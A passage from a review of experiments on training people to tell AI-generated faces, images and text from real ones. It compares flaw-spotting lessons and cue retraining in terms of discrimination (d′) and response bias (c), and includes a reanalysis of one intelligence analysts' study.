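| Super-recognisers, untrained | 63 | 41% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 76 | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
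| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 61 | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 70 | 51% | 49% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

In both groups, c fell by about a third of a standard deviation, but false alarms barely changed. If training only makes AI faces look more artificial, c falls by half the rise in d′ even though viewers become no more suspicious. For super-recognisers, this predicts a fall of 0.36, close to the actual 0.34. They caught far more AI faces without mistaking more real faces for AI. Ordinary viewers also caught more AI faces but became slightly more suspicious, though much less so than the people trained by Rehman and colleagues, whose false alarms rose by 15 points.

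Training removed hyperrealism in ordinary viewers but did not take them above chance. (In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, training that also taught which features indicate a real face did take people above chance.) Super-recognisers started at chance and finished clearly above it. The two groups' gains did not differ reliably. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' natural advantage doesn't come from noticing flaws, because if they had already been using the flaws, they should have gained less from training.

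In the side-by-side task, trained super-recognisers picked the AI face in 64% of pairs and untrained ones in 54%. The difference between trained and untrained ordinary viewers was smaller, at six points. Average d′ was 0.39 higher with training for super-recognisers and 0.23 higher for ordinary viewers. These gains were a little over half of those in the single-item task, although in theory the two tasks should give the same d′. The skill may not have carried over fully to pairs because the practice judgments used single faces, or the single-item scores may overstate the gain.

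Gray and colleagues also checked whether the training helped with most AI faces or only with a few that had obvious flaws. In the single-item task, trained ordinary viewers caught 47 of the 80 AI faces at least 10 points more often than untrained ones did. This is weak evidence of a broad gain in discrimination, because added suspicion would have the same effect. The results were much less even in the side-by-side task, where ordinary viewers' scores rose by more than 10 points on 30 of the 80 pairs and fell on 28. Some of that variation must be chance, since each pair had only about 65 answers from each group.

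As in Nightingale and Farid's work, the researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random. Pre-existing skill probably does not explain the super-recognisers' gain, because the trained ones scored slightly lower on some face-recognition tests. Still, Meike Ramon, a face-processing researcher who reviewed the paper, said that measuring how much an individual improves would require testing the same people before and after training. She also noted that nobody retested the participants later, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts.

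Trained people also took longer. In the single-item task, ordinary viewers spent about 3.0 seconds on each face if they were trained and 1.6 if they weren't, while super-recognisers spent 4.3 and 2.2 seconds respectively. Gray told Live Science that slowing down and inspecting the features is an important lesson for anyone judging a face. Among trained ordinary viewers, those who took longer tended to have a higher d′ (r = 0.32), but this wasn't true of trained super-recognisers or any of the untrained groups. Looking longer probably doesn't help much unless people know what to look for, but testing this would require a group told only to take more time.

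This kind of training also depends on the flaws being visible. Gray and colleagues compare it with research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document. Training helped people detect morphs that had blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those errors and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin, they found no benefit.

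### How much discrimination and bias change

The next table compares the changes across experiments that allow an estimate of both measures. The figures for Chen and colleagues cover the first lesson on all three courses. All differences come from unrounded values, and the false-alarm figure for McGuire and colleagues is calculated from their d′ and c.

| Training | Change in d′ | Change in c | Change in false alarms |
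|---|---|---|---|
| Bray and colleagues, advice | +0.20 | −0.17 | +3 points |
| Bray and colleagues, advice and reminders | +0.24 | −0.33 | +8 points |
| Rehman and colleagues | +0.20 | −0.53 | +15 points |
| Chen and colleagues | +0.39 | −0.32 | +5 points |
| McGuire and colleagues | +0.08 | −0.57 | about +21 points |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary viewers | +0.42 | −0.35 | +3 points |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 | −2 points |

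Flaw training changes both discrimination and response bias. For people without exceptional skills, d′ rises by about 0.1 to 0.4 and c falls by about 0.2 to 0.6. The gain in discrimination is probably real on average, since it appears in every row and in the side-by-side task, but it is not dependable. Only two teams, Gray and colleagues and McGuire and colleagues, tested d′ directly, and only Gray and colleagues found a reliable improvement.

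Larger shifts in bias didn't consistently come with larger gains in discrimination. The two largest falls in c came with two of the smallest gains in d′. False alarms rose least, or not at all, after the one-time advice and after the lesson with practice and feedback. Feedback may have held false alarms down in Gray and colleagues' study, but no experiment has compared the same flaw lesson with and without feedback.

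For an unbiased person judging equal numbers of real and AI faces, a rise in d′ from 0.4 to 0.8 would increase accuracy from 58% to 66%. That is near the top of the range for ordinary viewers. The side-by-side task gives a smaller estimate, about six more correct choices per hundred pairs.

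## Do the gains hold for newer image generators and for professionals?

Short lessons also help people detect images from newer generators, and they improve intelligence analysts' discrimination about as much as ordinary people's. With newer generators, however, the gains depend heavily on whether the lesson focuses on the generator that made the test images. A broader lesson can make people more suspicious without helping them tell AI faces from real ones.

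### Lessons on one generator or on five

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people on faces from five generators. StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and the more recent GRAM-HD are generative adversarial networks (GANs). The other two were Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), a diffusion model from 2024, and GPT-5's image generator as of mid-2025.

The researchers examined 500 AI faces and 500 photographs, sorted the visible flaws into 18 types and built two kinds of lesson from them. The general lesson covered all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Each specific lesson covered one generator in a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions. Both kinds explained the correct answer after each practice question.

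Each person was randomly assigned one kind of lesson and one generator. Everyone judged ten single images and ten side-by-side pairs before the lesson, then did the same with new images afterwards. The table gives average accuracy before and after.

| Generator | General lesson, single images | General lesson, side by side | Specific lesson, single images | Specific lesson, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
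| StyleGAN2 | 56.5 → 67.6% | 62.0 → 74.1% | 58.0 → 68.4% | 62.0 → 74.6% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3 → 72.0% | 67.5 → 81.6% | 65.1 → 79.2% | 66.5 → 89.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8 → 77.3% | 79.2 → 86.8% | 70.0 → 83.3% | 77.8 → 93.7% |
| SD3.5 | 88.0 → 81.2% | 92.7 → 93.2% | 89.4 → 97.4% | 97.2 → 98.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 → 75.7% | 80.8 → 85.3% | 82.0 → 93.9% | 89.1 → 96.1% |

Accuracy rose reliably in 13 of the 20 comparisons. Averaged over the five generators, the specific lessons raised accuracy by about 12 points in both tasks, while the general lesson raised it by 8 points when images were shown side by side and by only 3 when they were shown singly.

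The side-by-side gains suggest better discrimination. For GPT-5 faces, they correspond to a rise in d′ of about 0.25 after the general lesson and 0.75 after the specific one. The largest rise, about 1.1, came from the specific lesson on StyleGAN3. Guo and colleagues had found that StyleGAN3 faces often have faint oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin, which are hard to see without magnification.

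The study had no untrained group, and everyone assigned to a generator saw the same images. If the second set was easier than the first, scores would have risen without any learning. Practice alone probably explains little of the gain, since in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people averaged 53.8%, and those who came back for further sessions improved only slightly.

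Both groups judged the same images, so image difficulty can't explain differences between the two kinds of lesson. On single images, the gain from the specific lesson was larger by 14.8 points for SD3.5 and 11.3 points for GPT-5, although the group that took the specific GPT-5 lesson had started about 7 points higher. For the three GANs, the differences between lessons could be due to chance.

Untrained people found the newer generators easier to detect than StyleGAN2. They got about 89% of single images right for SD3.5 and 78% for GPT-5, but only 57% for StyleGAN2. More than half of the SD3.5 and GPT-5 faces in the researchers' sample looked too polished, which untrained people can notice without inspecting details. The choice of real photographs may also have contributed, because they came from the collection used to train StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, so faces from those generators tend to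 share the photographs' framing and lighting.

People aged 18 to 24 did best before training, especially with SD3.5, GPT-5 and GRAM-HD. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports a similar pattern. In that study, d′ fell with age while c stayed near 0 from people's twenties to their sixties, so younger people's advantage was in discrimination.

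### When accuracy falls but discrimination does not

After the general lesson, accuracy on single SD3.5 images fell from 88.0% to 81.2% (p = 0.015). When images were shown side by side, accuracy barely changed, from 92.7% to 93.2%. These two changes differed significantly (p = 0.017).

A shift in response bias would produce this pattern. If the lesson had made people worse at telling SD3.5 faces from photographs, they should also have chosen the wrong face more often in pairs. Scores on pairs were already so high that a small gain might not have shown, but a substantial loss would have. Harder images can't explain the fall either, because people who took the specific lesson improved from 89.4% to 97.4% on the same images.

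A shift in criterion alone could produce the fall in accuracy, with no change in d′. An unbiased person who gets 88% of single images right has a d′ of about 2.35. If that person's criterion moves from 0 to −0.8, accuracy falls to 81%, because the person now catches 98% of the AI faces but also labels 35% of the real photographs as AI.

The separate results for real and AI faces support this explanation. People already caught more than 90% of the SD3.5 faces before the general lesson, and that share did not change reliably afterward, but their accuracy on real photographs fell (p < 0.001). Half of the single images were real, so if detection of AI faces stayed constant, the overall drop of 6.8 points means accuracy on the photographs fell by about 14 points.

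Guo and colleagues suggest that the general lesson's cues were poorly matched to SD3.5. Such a mismatch could make people too suspicious, because looking for a flaw that a generator never produces doesn't help them catch its images but can cause a false alarm when a real photograph contains something similar. Annotators found only five of the 18 types of flaw in the GPT-5 faces, and the general lesson also reduced accuracy on real photographs in the GPT-5 group (p = 0.048). However, the published flaw frequencies cover only AI images, so they don't show which of these "flaws" are also common in real photographs.

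The paper's wording can obscure this shift. Guo and colleagues write that training increased "sensitivity" to deepfakes, meaning the hit rate (the share of deepfakes people caught), but in signal detection theory "sensitivity" means d′. The hit rate rose reliably in nine of the ten combinations of lesson and generator. After training, people were also more accurate on AI faces than on real ones in all ten, which implies a bias towards answering "AI" in every group.

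The bias toward answering "AI" was smaller or did less harm after the specific lessons, none of which reliably reduced accuracy on real photographs. Overall accuracy for GPT-5 was 93.9%, so people called at most about 12% of the real photographs AI, and that many only if they caught every AI face. For SD3.5, the maximum is about 5%.

### Lessons about everyday images

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on images of many kinds, including everyday scenes and possible political disinformation. They analysed results from 1,112 Americans, then repeated the experiment with another 561. Each person either had no lesson or took one of the following:

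- written hints about errors in anatomy, style, objects, physics and social context
- the same hints, each illustrated with an AI image
- a game in which people clicked on the error in each of those images
- ten practice judgments with feedback but no hints
- a short explanation of how image generators work

Everyone then judged ten AI images and five real ones. The illustrated hints raised the hit rate from 61.3% to 74.3% in the first experiment and from 68.5% to 81.1% in the second. The next table shows how each lesson group differed from the untrained group in d′ and c, calculated from the groups' average rates.

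| Lesson | d′, first experiment | d′, second experiment | c, first experiment | c, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written hints | +0.16 | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Illustrated hints | +0.21 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Game | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| Practice with feedback | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

Illustrated hints improved discrimination most in both experiments. In the second, they raised hits by almost 13 points without increasing false alarms. The game used the same hints and images, but in the second experiment it raised hits by 9 points and false alarms by 8.5, leaving d′ almost unchanged. Geissler and colleagues count the game's result as a reliable improvement in detecting deepfakes.

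They also conclude that the lessons generally did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested whether any change in accuracy on real images was smaller than 5 points, and every test in the first experiment was inconclusive. For illustrated hints, the results were compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 9. Each person judged only five real images, so even large groups gave imprecise estimates.

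Practice with feedback had little effect on either discrimination or bias. This suggests that feedback alone isn't enough, but ten judgments may be too few to learn from. The feedback lesson also didn't explain what was wrong with the images, whereas the practice questions in Guo and colleagues' lessons did.

### Generators that the lesson did not cover

A lesson about one generator is useful outside the laboratory only if people know which generator they are likely to face, or if the lesson also works on others. Guo and colleagues did not test whether lessons work on generators they don't cover, since even the general lesson covered every generator in the test.

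Geissler and colleagues used more varied images. Four of the five examples in the illustrated hints came from DALL-E 3, while the test also included Midjourney images and AI images that had gone viral. In the first experiment, the illustrated hints raised hits by about 15 points on non-viral images and 11 on viral ones. Written hints raised them by 11 and 5 points. People already found the viral images easier without training, which may have left less room for improvement.

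These results suggest that general hints can help with images from other sources. But the results measure only hits, and the viral images did not come from one identified new generator. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, lessons on StyleGAN3 faces also raised d′ for StyleGAN2 faces, but the two generators are closely related. None of these experiments taught people about GANs and then measured d′ on images from a generator like GPT-5, whose images have few of the same flaws.

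### Do the gains last?

Five months after the lesson, Guo and colleagues retested 342 of the people they had trained. Average changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a reliable decline.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the gains lasted in full. Each combination of lesson and generator had only about 34 people, so the study could easily have missed a loss of several points. People also judged the same images as in the test after the lesson. They then judged 20 new single images, and the results were similar. The researchers treated that comparison as descriptive because the new images might have differed in difficulty.

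The largest rise was on single SD3.5 images after the general lesson. Among people who returned, accuracy rose from 79.8% just after the lesson to 86.2% five months later, close to the original group's 88.0% before training. The change could be chance, but it would also fit with their extra suspicion wearing off. In that case, accuracy could improve even though people had forgotten some of the lesson.

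Geissler and colleagues retested people after only two weeks and compared them with an untrained group. In the first experiment, none of the lessons still had a reliable effect on hits. In the second, people who had seen illustrated hints still caught more AI images than untrained people did (77.5% against 68.9%), but they also mistook more real images for AI (24.3% against 21.3%). Their advantage in d′ had shrunk from 0.21 to 0.08 in the first experiment and from 0.39 to 0.16 in the second.

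The five-month result may look better because those lessons were longer and included practice with explanations. The comparisons also differ. Guo and colleagues compared people's scores at five months with their own scores just after training, so the result can't show how well untrained people would have done on the later test.

### The lesson for intelligence analysts

A 30-minute lesson using images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly raised intelligence analysts' d′ by 0.36. An instructor showed them 50 AI images and seven real photographs. The photographs had ordinary defects, such as compression and focus problems, to teach analysts that a defect alone doesn't mean an image is AI-generated. Each analyst judged about 40 images before the lesson and 40 afterwards, for a total of 2,544 judgments across the group.

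The analysts had no obvious advantage over the public. They got about 70% of the images right before training, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the test images came. The analysts also leaned slightly towards answering "AI" before training, calling about 36% of real photographs AI.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised overall accuracy by 9 points, mostly because accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. That result would set the lesson apart from most flaw training, but the paper's regression table implies a smaller overall gain that came mainly from AI images.

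The problem lies in how the analysis separates training from image difficulty. Half of the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, while the other half judged the sets in the opposite order. Suppose training adds *t* points to accuracy and set A is *s* points easier than set B. The two groups' scores then change as follows:

change in the A-then-B group = t − s

change in the B-then-A group = t + s

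The average of the two changes is *t*, the effect of training. The difference between them is 2*s*, twice the difference in difficulty between the image sets. Kamali and colleagues used this difference, the interaction between order and phase in their regression, as the effect of training.

StatsDirect's *Crossover Tests* applies the same arithmetic to medical trials in which two groups receive two treatments in opposite orders. Because the groups swap treatments, the difference between their changes is twice the treatment effect. In the analysts' experiment, the groups swapped image sets instead, and everyone took the lesson at the same point.

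The next table shows each group's average accuracy, calculated from the published regression coefficients. Those coefficients are rounded to two decimal places, so the average changes could be off by up to about 0.75 points.

| Images | A-then-B group, before | A-then-B group, after | B-then-A group, before | B-then-A group, after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 73% | 68% | 78% | +5.5 points |
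| Real | 67% | 63% | 61% | 71% | +3 points |
| AI | 78% | 84% | 77% | 87% | +8 points |
| Matched pairs, both correct | 58% | 58% | 53% | 64% | +5.5 points |

On real images, one group fell by 4 points and the other rose by 10, for an average gain of 3. The 14-point difference suggests that set A's photographs were about 7 points easier than set B's.

The two groups were made up of different people, so the margin of error around their average change is half the margin around the difference between their changes. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 9 points for the overall gain, 3 to 13 for AI images and −4 to 10 for real images. The gain on AI images is therefore reliable, but the gain on real images could be due to chance because its interval includes zero.

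The paper's signal detection results fit these corrected figures. Averaged across the two groups, hits rose from 77.5% to 85.5% and false alarms fell from 36% to 33%. Those rates imply that d′ rose by 0.38 and c fell by 0.11, close to the published changes of 0.36 and −0.12. If accuracy had risen by 14.2 points on real images and 4 on AI images, as the paper reports, d′ would have risen by about 0.56 and c by about 0.14, so response bias would have shifted towards "real" rather than towards "AI" as published.

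In the same paper, analysts with no forensics experience improved by an average of 9.2 points, those with less than a year by 5.4, and those with more than a year by 2.0. Each group had about ten people, so these figures again suggest an overall gain of about 5.5 points.

Two web pages still repeat the original claim without a correction. The abstract on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, which lists the paper as forthcoming, attributes the improvement to a 14.2-point gain on real images. Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) gives the same explanation and reports that accuracy rose to 82%, although neither group exceeded 78% in the reconstructed averages.

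The gain in d′ doesn't depend on the mistaken figure, because Kamali and colleagues averaged the two orders in that analysis. Analysts caught more AI images without calling more photographs AI, a better result than that of the game or the general lesson on SD3.5. The real photographs in the lesson may have helped, but the experiment didn't test a lesson without them. It also had no untrained group, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

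The paper's conclusion about portraits has the same problem as its conclusion about real images. Kamali and colleagues report that training improved accuracy on portraits by 39.8 points and may have reduced it on full-body images by 11.6, though the second result could be chance. Both figures are differences between the two groups' changes, and they don't show which kinds of image the lesson helped with most. If training helped both groups equally, the figures mean that set A's portraits were about 20 points easier than set B's and its full-body images about 6 points harder.

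## Can people learn to use cues that they have been reading backwards?

People can learn to do this, at least for faces from the StyleGAN family of generators. Cue retraining teaches them which overall impressions of a face point to AI and which point to a real person. Two research teams have used it to improve discrimination in about an hour or less.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) had people rate labelled real and AI faces on six qualities. The other course, DISCERN-AI, combines explicit advice with practice and feedback. A University of Southampton team led by Mansi Pattni and Tina Seabrooke developed it and tested it in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*.

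### Which cues mislead people

Image generators learn patterns that millions of photographs share and use them to compose new faces, so these faces tend towards the average, as Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains. Natalie Ebner, who led the brain-scan study that the University of Florida announced, says average faces are less distinct, more attractive and easier to process.

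The table shows what several impressions indicate about StyleGAN faces, how untrained people use them, and which course covers them.

| Impression | What it indicates | How untrained people use it | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | AI | As a sign of a real person | Both |
| Memorable | Real | As a sign of AI | Both |
| Familiar | AI | As a sign of a real person | DISCERN-AI |
| Distinctive | Real | Hardly at all | Both |
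| Polished image | AI | Often overlook it | DISCERN-AI |
| Attractive | AI | Correctly | Dawel and colleagues |
| Symmetrical | AI | Correctly, or not at all | Dawel and colleagues |
| Smooth skin | Neither | As a sign of AI | DISCERN-AI |

People read only the first three cues backwards. The entry for symmetry is uncertain because Miller and colleagues found that people used this cue correctly but weakly, while the British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes it as one that people failed to use. Dawel and colleagues also cover expressiveness, which tends to be lower in AI faces.

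In *Foto-detektivi* (2026), a BBC News article that the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje republished, Dawel suggests that some of the confusion comes from experience with earlier AI faces, which looked odd and led people to expect the same of newer ones. Now the slightly odd, asymmetrical faces usually belong to real people. If Dawel is right, training people to look for flaws could make the problem worse by reinforcing that expectation.

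### Rating a hundred labelled faces

Dawel and colleagues tested 45 adults before and after about an hour of training. During training, participants saw roughly 100 labelled faces, half of them AI-generated, and rated each for distinctiveness, memorability, expressiveness, symmetry, proportionality and attractiveness. The researchers never told them whether each quality suggested a real or an AI-generated face, so participants had to learn this by rating the labelled faces.

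In one test, participants saw three faces and had to find the AI-generated one. Oslobođenje reports that they were right 41% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%, so they began slightly above chance.

The abstract gives neither d′ nor c, but this test allows an estimate of d′. A person chooses correctly when the AI face looks more artificial than both real ones, which happens with probability

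P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)² dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(x)² is the chance that both real faces leave a weaker impression than x. Solving for d′ gives about 0.26 before training and 1.70 after. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages. As in a side-by-side task, general suspicion can't explain the gain, but the test also can't measure c.

The gain in d′ of about 1.4 is larger than any in the flaw-training experiments, but the final d′ is not. After Guo and colleagues' specific lesson on StyleGAN3, people picked the AI face in 89.2% of pairs, a d′ of about 1.75. They had started higher, at about 0.6, and judged different images. Dawel and colleagues describe training on visible flaws as largely ineffective, which seems too strong given that result. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same faces.

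Every participant improved, and the best came close to perfect scores. The test faces had not appeared in the training, so people could not have remembered the answers. A separate control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out practice as an explanation. Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only after training.

A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new participants. According to The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*, the course takes about 30 minutes. Eric Mah, one of the Canadian researchers, told ANU that the new group improved just as much as the original one.

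The published figures for the replication are less clear. MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* quotes Jim Tanaka, who led the Canadian team, as saying accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent". That could mean nearly 30 percentage points or a proportional increase, and it may not refer to the three-face test. Either way, it is smaller than the 40-point rise on the three-face test in the original study.

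The experiment doesn't show what made the training work, because participants both saw labelled faces and rated them, and no group did only one of the two. Labels alone are probably not enough, since Nightingale and Farid's trained participants did not improve with feedback. Rating the six qualities may have helped by drawing attention to differences that people would otherwise have ignored or misread.

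### What DISCERN-AI teaches

The DISCERN-AI training teaches people directly how to use the cues. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a three-part session lasting 15 to 20 minutes. The first part corrects how people interpret proportions, familiarity and memorability, the three cues they read backwards. The second covers cues that people overlook, such as a highly polished image. The third teaches people to disregard smooth skin and smiling, which they treat as warning signs although neither helps.

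In the University of Southampton's plan for the project, people also practise in blocks that each deal with one feature and use faces that show it clearly. They see real and AI faces in mixed order and guess which is which before seeing the answer. The plan has the control group play Tetris for the same length of time.

The researchers ran four experiments with 661 participants in total, and registered their plans for all four in advance:

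- **Experiment 1** tested the same people before and after the full course.
- **Experiment 2** gave people either the course or a control task, then tested both groups.
- **Experiments 3A and 3B** used a shortened course or a control task, with one test straight afterwards and another 20 days later.

Untrained people performed below chance in every experiment, and trained people performed above it. Training raised hits and lowered false alarms. A change in response bias alone cannot do both, so the training improved discrimination.

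Neither the abstract nor the university's account gives d′, c or any other effect size. Because hits rose while false alarms fell, any shift in c must have been smaller than half the gain in d′. But that gain could be modest, since "above chance" could mean just over half right. The trainees were less accurate than computer models trained on the same cues, which reached 94%.

Flaw training often raised false alarms, and the content of the lessons may explain why cue retraining had a different effect. A list of flaws gives people reasons only to answer "AI". Cue retraining also gives them reasons to answer "real", because it teaches that a distinctive or memorable face probably belongs to a real person. Some photographs that used to look fake should then look genuine. Both retraining courses also include many real faces, unlike most of the flaw lessons.

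Trained people still performed above chance after 20 days. This is better evidence of lasting learning than Guo and colleagues' five-month result, because the experiments included people who had done only a control task. The test was also a surprise, so participants had no reason to study for it. However, the abstract doesn't give the share of the original gain that remained. Dawel and colleagues have not yet shown that the benefits of their course last.

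How much people gain from correcting their cues must depend on where they start. *Discriminating between Real and AI-Generated Faces* (Pagan-Maldonado, Muntunga and Duffy, 2026) reports that 400 people classified 65% of StyleGAN and real faces correctly, and it doesn't mention any training. If those people had no response bias, their d′ was about 0.77. They were already using more cues correctly than incorrectly, so they would have less to gain from a lesson in reversing cues.

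### Finer perception or a corrected rule?

A viewer's d′ can rise because they see more or because they interpret the same impressions better. Suppose AI faces look better proportioned than real ones by half a standard deviation, and a viewer judges only by proportions. If the viewer takes good proportions as a sign of a real person, d′ is −0.5. If the viewer reverses that rule, d′ rises to +0.5, although they see proportions no better than before.

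Suppose the viewer also uses memorability, which is equally informative and varies independently of proportions. If the viewer gives both cues equal weight, d′ is −0.71 when they read both backwards and 0.71 when they read both correctly. If they read only one correctly, the cues cancel out and d′ is 0. Someone who appears unable to tell the faces apart may therefore have useful information that they could use if they corrected their rule.

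Participants in the study by Dawel and colleagues began with a d′ of about 0.26, so reversing every answer would have made them worse. Correcting how they read some cues while leaving the rest unchanged could have helped a great deal.

Untrained impressions seem to contain enough information for such a large gain. Miller and colleagues' classifier reached a d′ of about 3.1, but it used ratings averaged over about 20 people, which removes much of the inconsistency in individual impressions. One person's ratings would support a d′ of 3.1/√20, or about 0.7, if all the variation within the real and AI groups came from that inconsistency, and the full 3.1 if none of it did. The trained participants' 1.70 lies between these limits, so a corrected rule could account for it. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different faces and the calculation assumes that raters' errors were independent.

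Brain recordings also suggest that people register differences they fail to use. *People frequently perceive AI-generated faces as more authentic than real faces* (Dolan, 2023) describes work led by Mic Moshel at Macquarie University, in which brain activity distinguished AI-generated images from real ones better than chance, even when people could not say which were which. This doesn't prove that a new rule would be enough, because the brain may respond to image details that people cannot consult when they decide.

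Tanaka favours the other interpretation and compares the training to developing "perceptual expertise". MacLaurin reports that trained participants became faster as well as more accurate, whereas people whom Gray and colleagues taught about flaws took almost twice as long as untrained people. Getting faster is consistent with perceptual expertise, but people also get faster when they have a clear rule or have done the task before.

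Differences between people suggest that perception plays some role. People with good object recognition are better at detecting AI faces. In *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces*, Chow and McGugin (2026) attribute this advantage to robust visual processing and suggest that these people depend less on particular cues. Two people who learn the same rule could therefore still reach different levels of d′. The finding doesn't show that a short course improves anyone's perception.

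The corrected rule is the simpler explanation, especially for DISCERN-AI, which states the rule outright. Researchers could test it by having people rate unlabelled faces before and after training. If training sharpens perception, the ratings should become more consistent or differ more between real and AI faces. If people only learn a new rule, their ratings should stay the same while their verdicts change. The ratings that Dawel and colleagues collected during training can't show which explanation is right, because participants could see the labels and may have rated a face as more symmetrical because they knew it was AI.

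Another test would be to give people the rule in one sentence. Ebner comes close to this by advising people to think twice "if something looks too good to be true". If that advice worked as well as an hour of rating faces, better perception would be very unlikely to be the main cause of the gain.

### If generators stop producing average faces

Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions may be a more durable defence than flaws because they reflect biases inherent in generative AI. A software update or a different prompt can remove a misshapen ear, and fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious errors. Generators' tendency to produce average faces comes from how they learn, so it may be harder to remove.

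This is plausible, but fraudsters can also choose among flawless faces. Someone who discards pictures with bad teeth could also discard the blandest faces, or ask the generator for a crooked nose and a strong expression. AI faces might then remain more symmetrical than real ones on average, even if the faces used in fraud did not.

A corrected rule works only while AI faces keep differing from real ones in the same way. If AI faces became as distinctive and asymmetrical as real ones, a person who relied only on those cues would have a d′ of 0. If AI faces became more distinctive and asymmetrical than real ones, that person's d′ would turn negative again, this time because of the training. People with finer perception might do better because they could notice other differences, but they would still need labelled examples from the new generator to learn what those differences meant.

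Trained viewers would also be more likely to mistake some real people for AI fakes. A trained viewer with a d′ of 1.70 and no response bias wrongly rejects about 20% of real faces. If retouched professional portraits looked to this viewer halfway between the average real face and the average AI face, the viewer would reject half of them.

The value of a cue seems to vary between sets of images. DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smooth skin, but most of Sulimani and colleagues' participants said they had relied on skin texture. Sulimani and colleagues suggest that this choice of cue may explain why their participants did better than those of Miller and colleagues. If so, advice to ignore skin might have made Sulimani and colleagues' participants less accurate.

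Neither team has shown that its training works on newer generators. DISCERN-AI used StyleGAN2, and Dawel and colleagues also used StyleGAN faces. The test faces were new to participants but came from the same family of generators as the training faces. Dawel told ANU that the team now needs to find out whether the training generalises.

AI portraits based on real people would be a demanding test. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 to make close AI counterparts of real portraits. If a counterpart keeps the original person's proportions and asymmetries, those cues won't help people tell the two apart. Polish may be a more useful cue for newer generators. Many of Gauthier's participants could tell ChatGPT faces from webcam photographs but labelled them the wrong way round, so a correct rule about polish might be all they needed.

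## What does training do for AI-written text, synthetic voices and deepfake videos?

Feedback can make people better at telling AI-written text from human writing, and some people who often write with language models are very good at this without training. The evidence that training improves discrimination is weaker for voices and videos. A short course on synthetic voices mostly made listeners more likely to answer "AI", and few video studies separate discrimination from response bias.

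### Feedback on pairs of texts

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 17 pairs of short texts to 254 native Czech speakers and asked them which text in each pair a human had written. For each pair, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text and had it continue in the same style. They paired about 100 words of this continuation with about 100 words from later in the original. They randomly assigned participants either to learn the correct answer after every pair or to see their results only at the end.

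People with feedback got 65.1% of the pairs right, and people without it got 55.4%. Because the texts came in pairs, a general tendency to answer "AI" can't explain the difference. The scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. They don't show how often these people would mistake human writing for AI if they saw one text at a time.

The averages understate what people had learned by the end, because they include the first few pairs. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial (p < 0.001), which implies an increase from roughly 55% correct at the start to 75% at the end. Without feedback, people did not improve reliably, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. The experiment used one language model and one session, so it can't show whether the skill lasts or works on other models.

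Feedback helped much less with images in the experiments by Geissler and colleagues, where ten practice judgments with feedback hardly changed d′. The Czech participants saw more examples, and each time the feedback showed them a labelled human text and a labelled AI text on the same subject, which may have made the differences easier to notice. Nobody has tested whether the pairing matters.

### Mistaken beliefs about AI writing

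Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Always following that rule would give the right answer in about 30% of pairs, while always choosing the harder text as human would give it in about 70%, which is better than the feedback group's average. People made a similar mistake with AI faces, whose proportions they took as a sign that the faces were human.

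Feedback reduced this mistake but didn't eliminate it. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when the human text seemed more readable, compared with 3.4 times higher in the feedback group. A few people in the group without feedback, but none in the feedback group, were wrong on most pairs, as they would be if they kept applying a bad rule.

People without feedback also seemed to expect AI to write in a formal, static style, like an administrative document. They did better when the AI text fitted that stereotype and worse when it read like spontaneous speech or a story. In the feedback group, these differences in style mostly stopped predicting whether people were right. Much of the learning may therefore have been giving up mistaken rules for spotting AI text.

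Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, scoring below 50% at the top of the seven-point scale. People who received feedback were usually right when they felt very sure.

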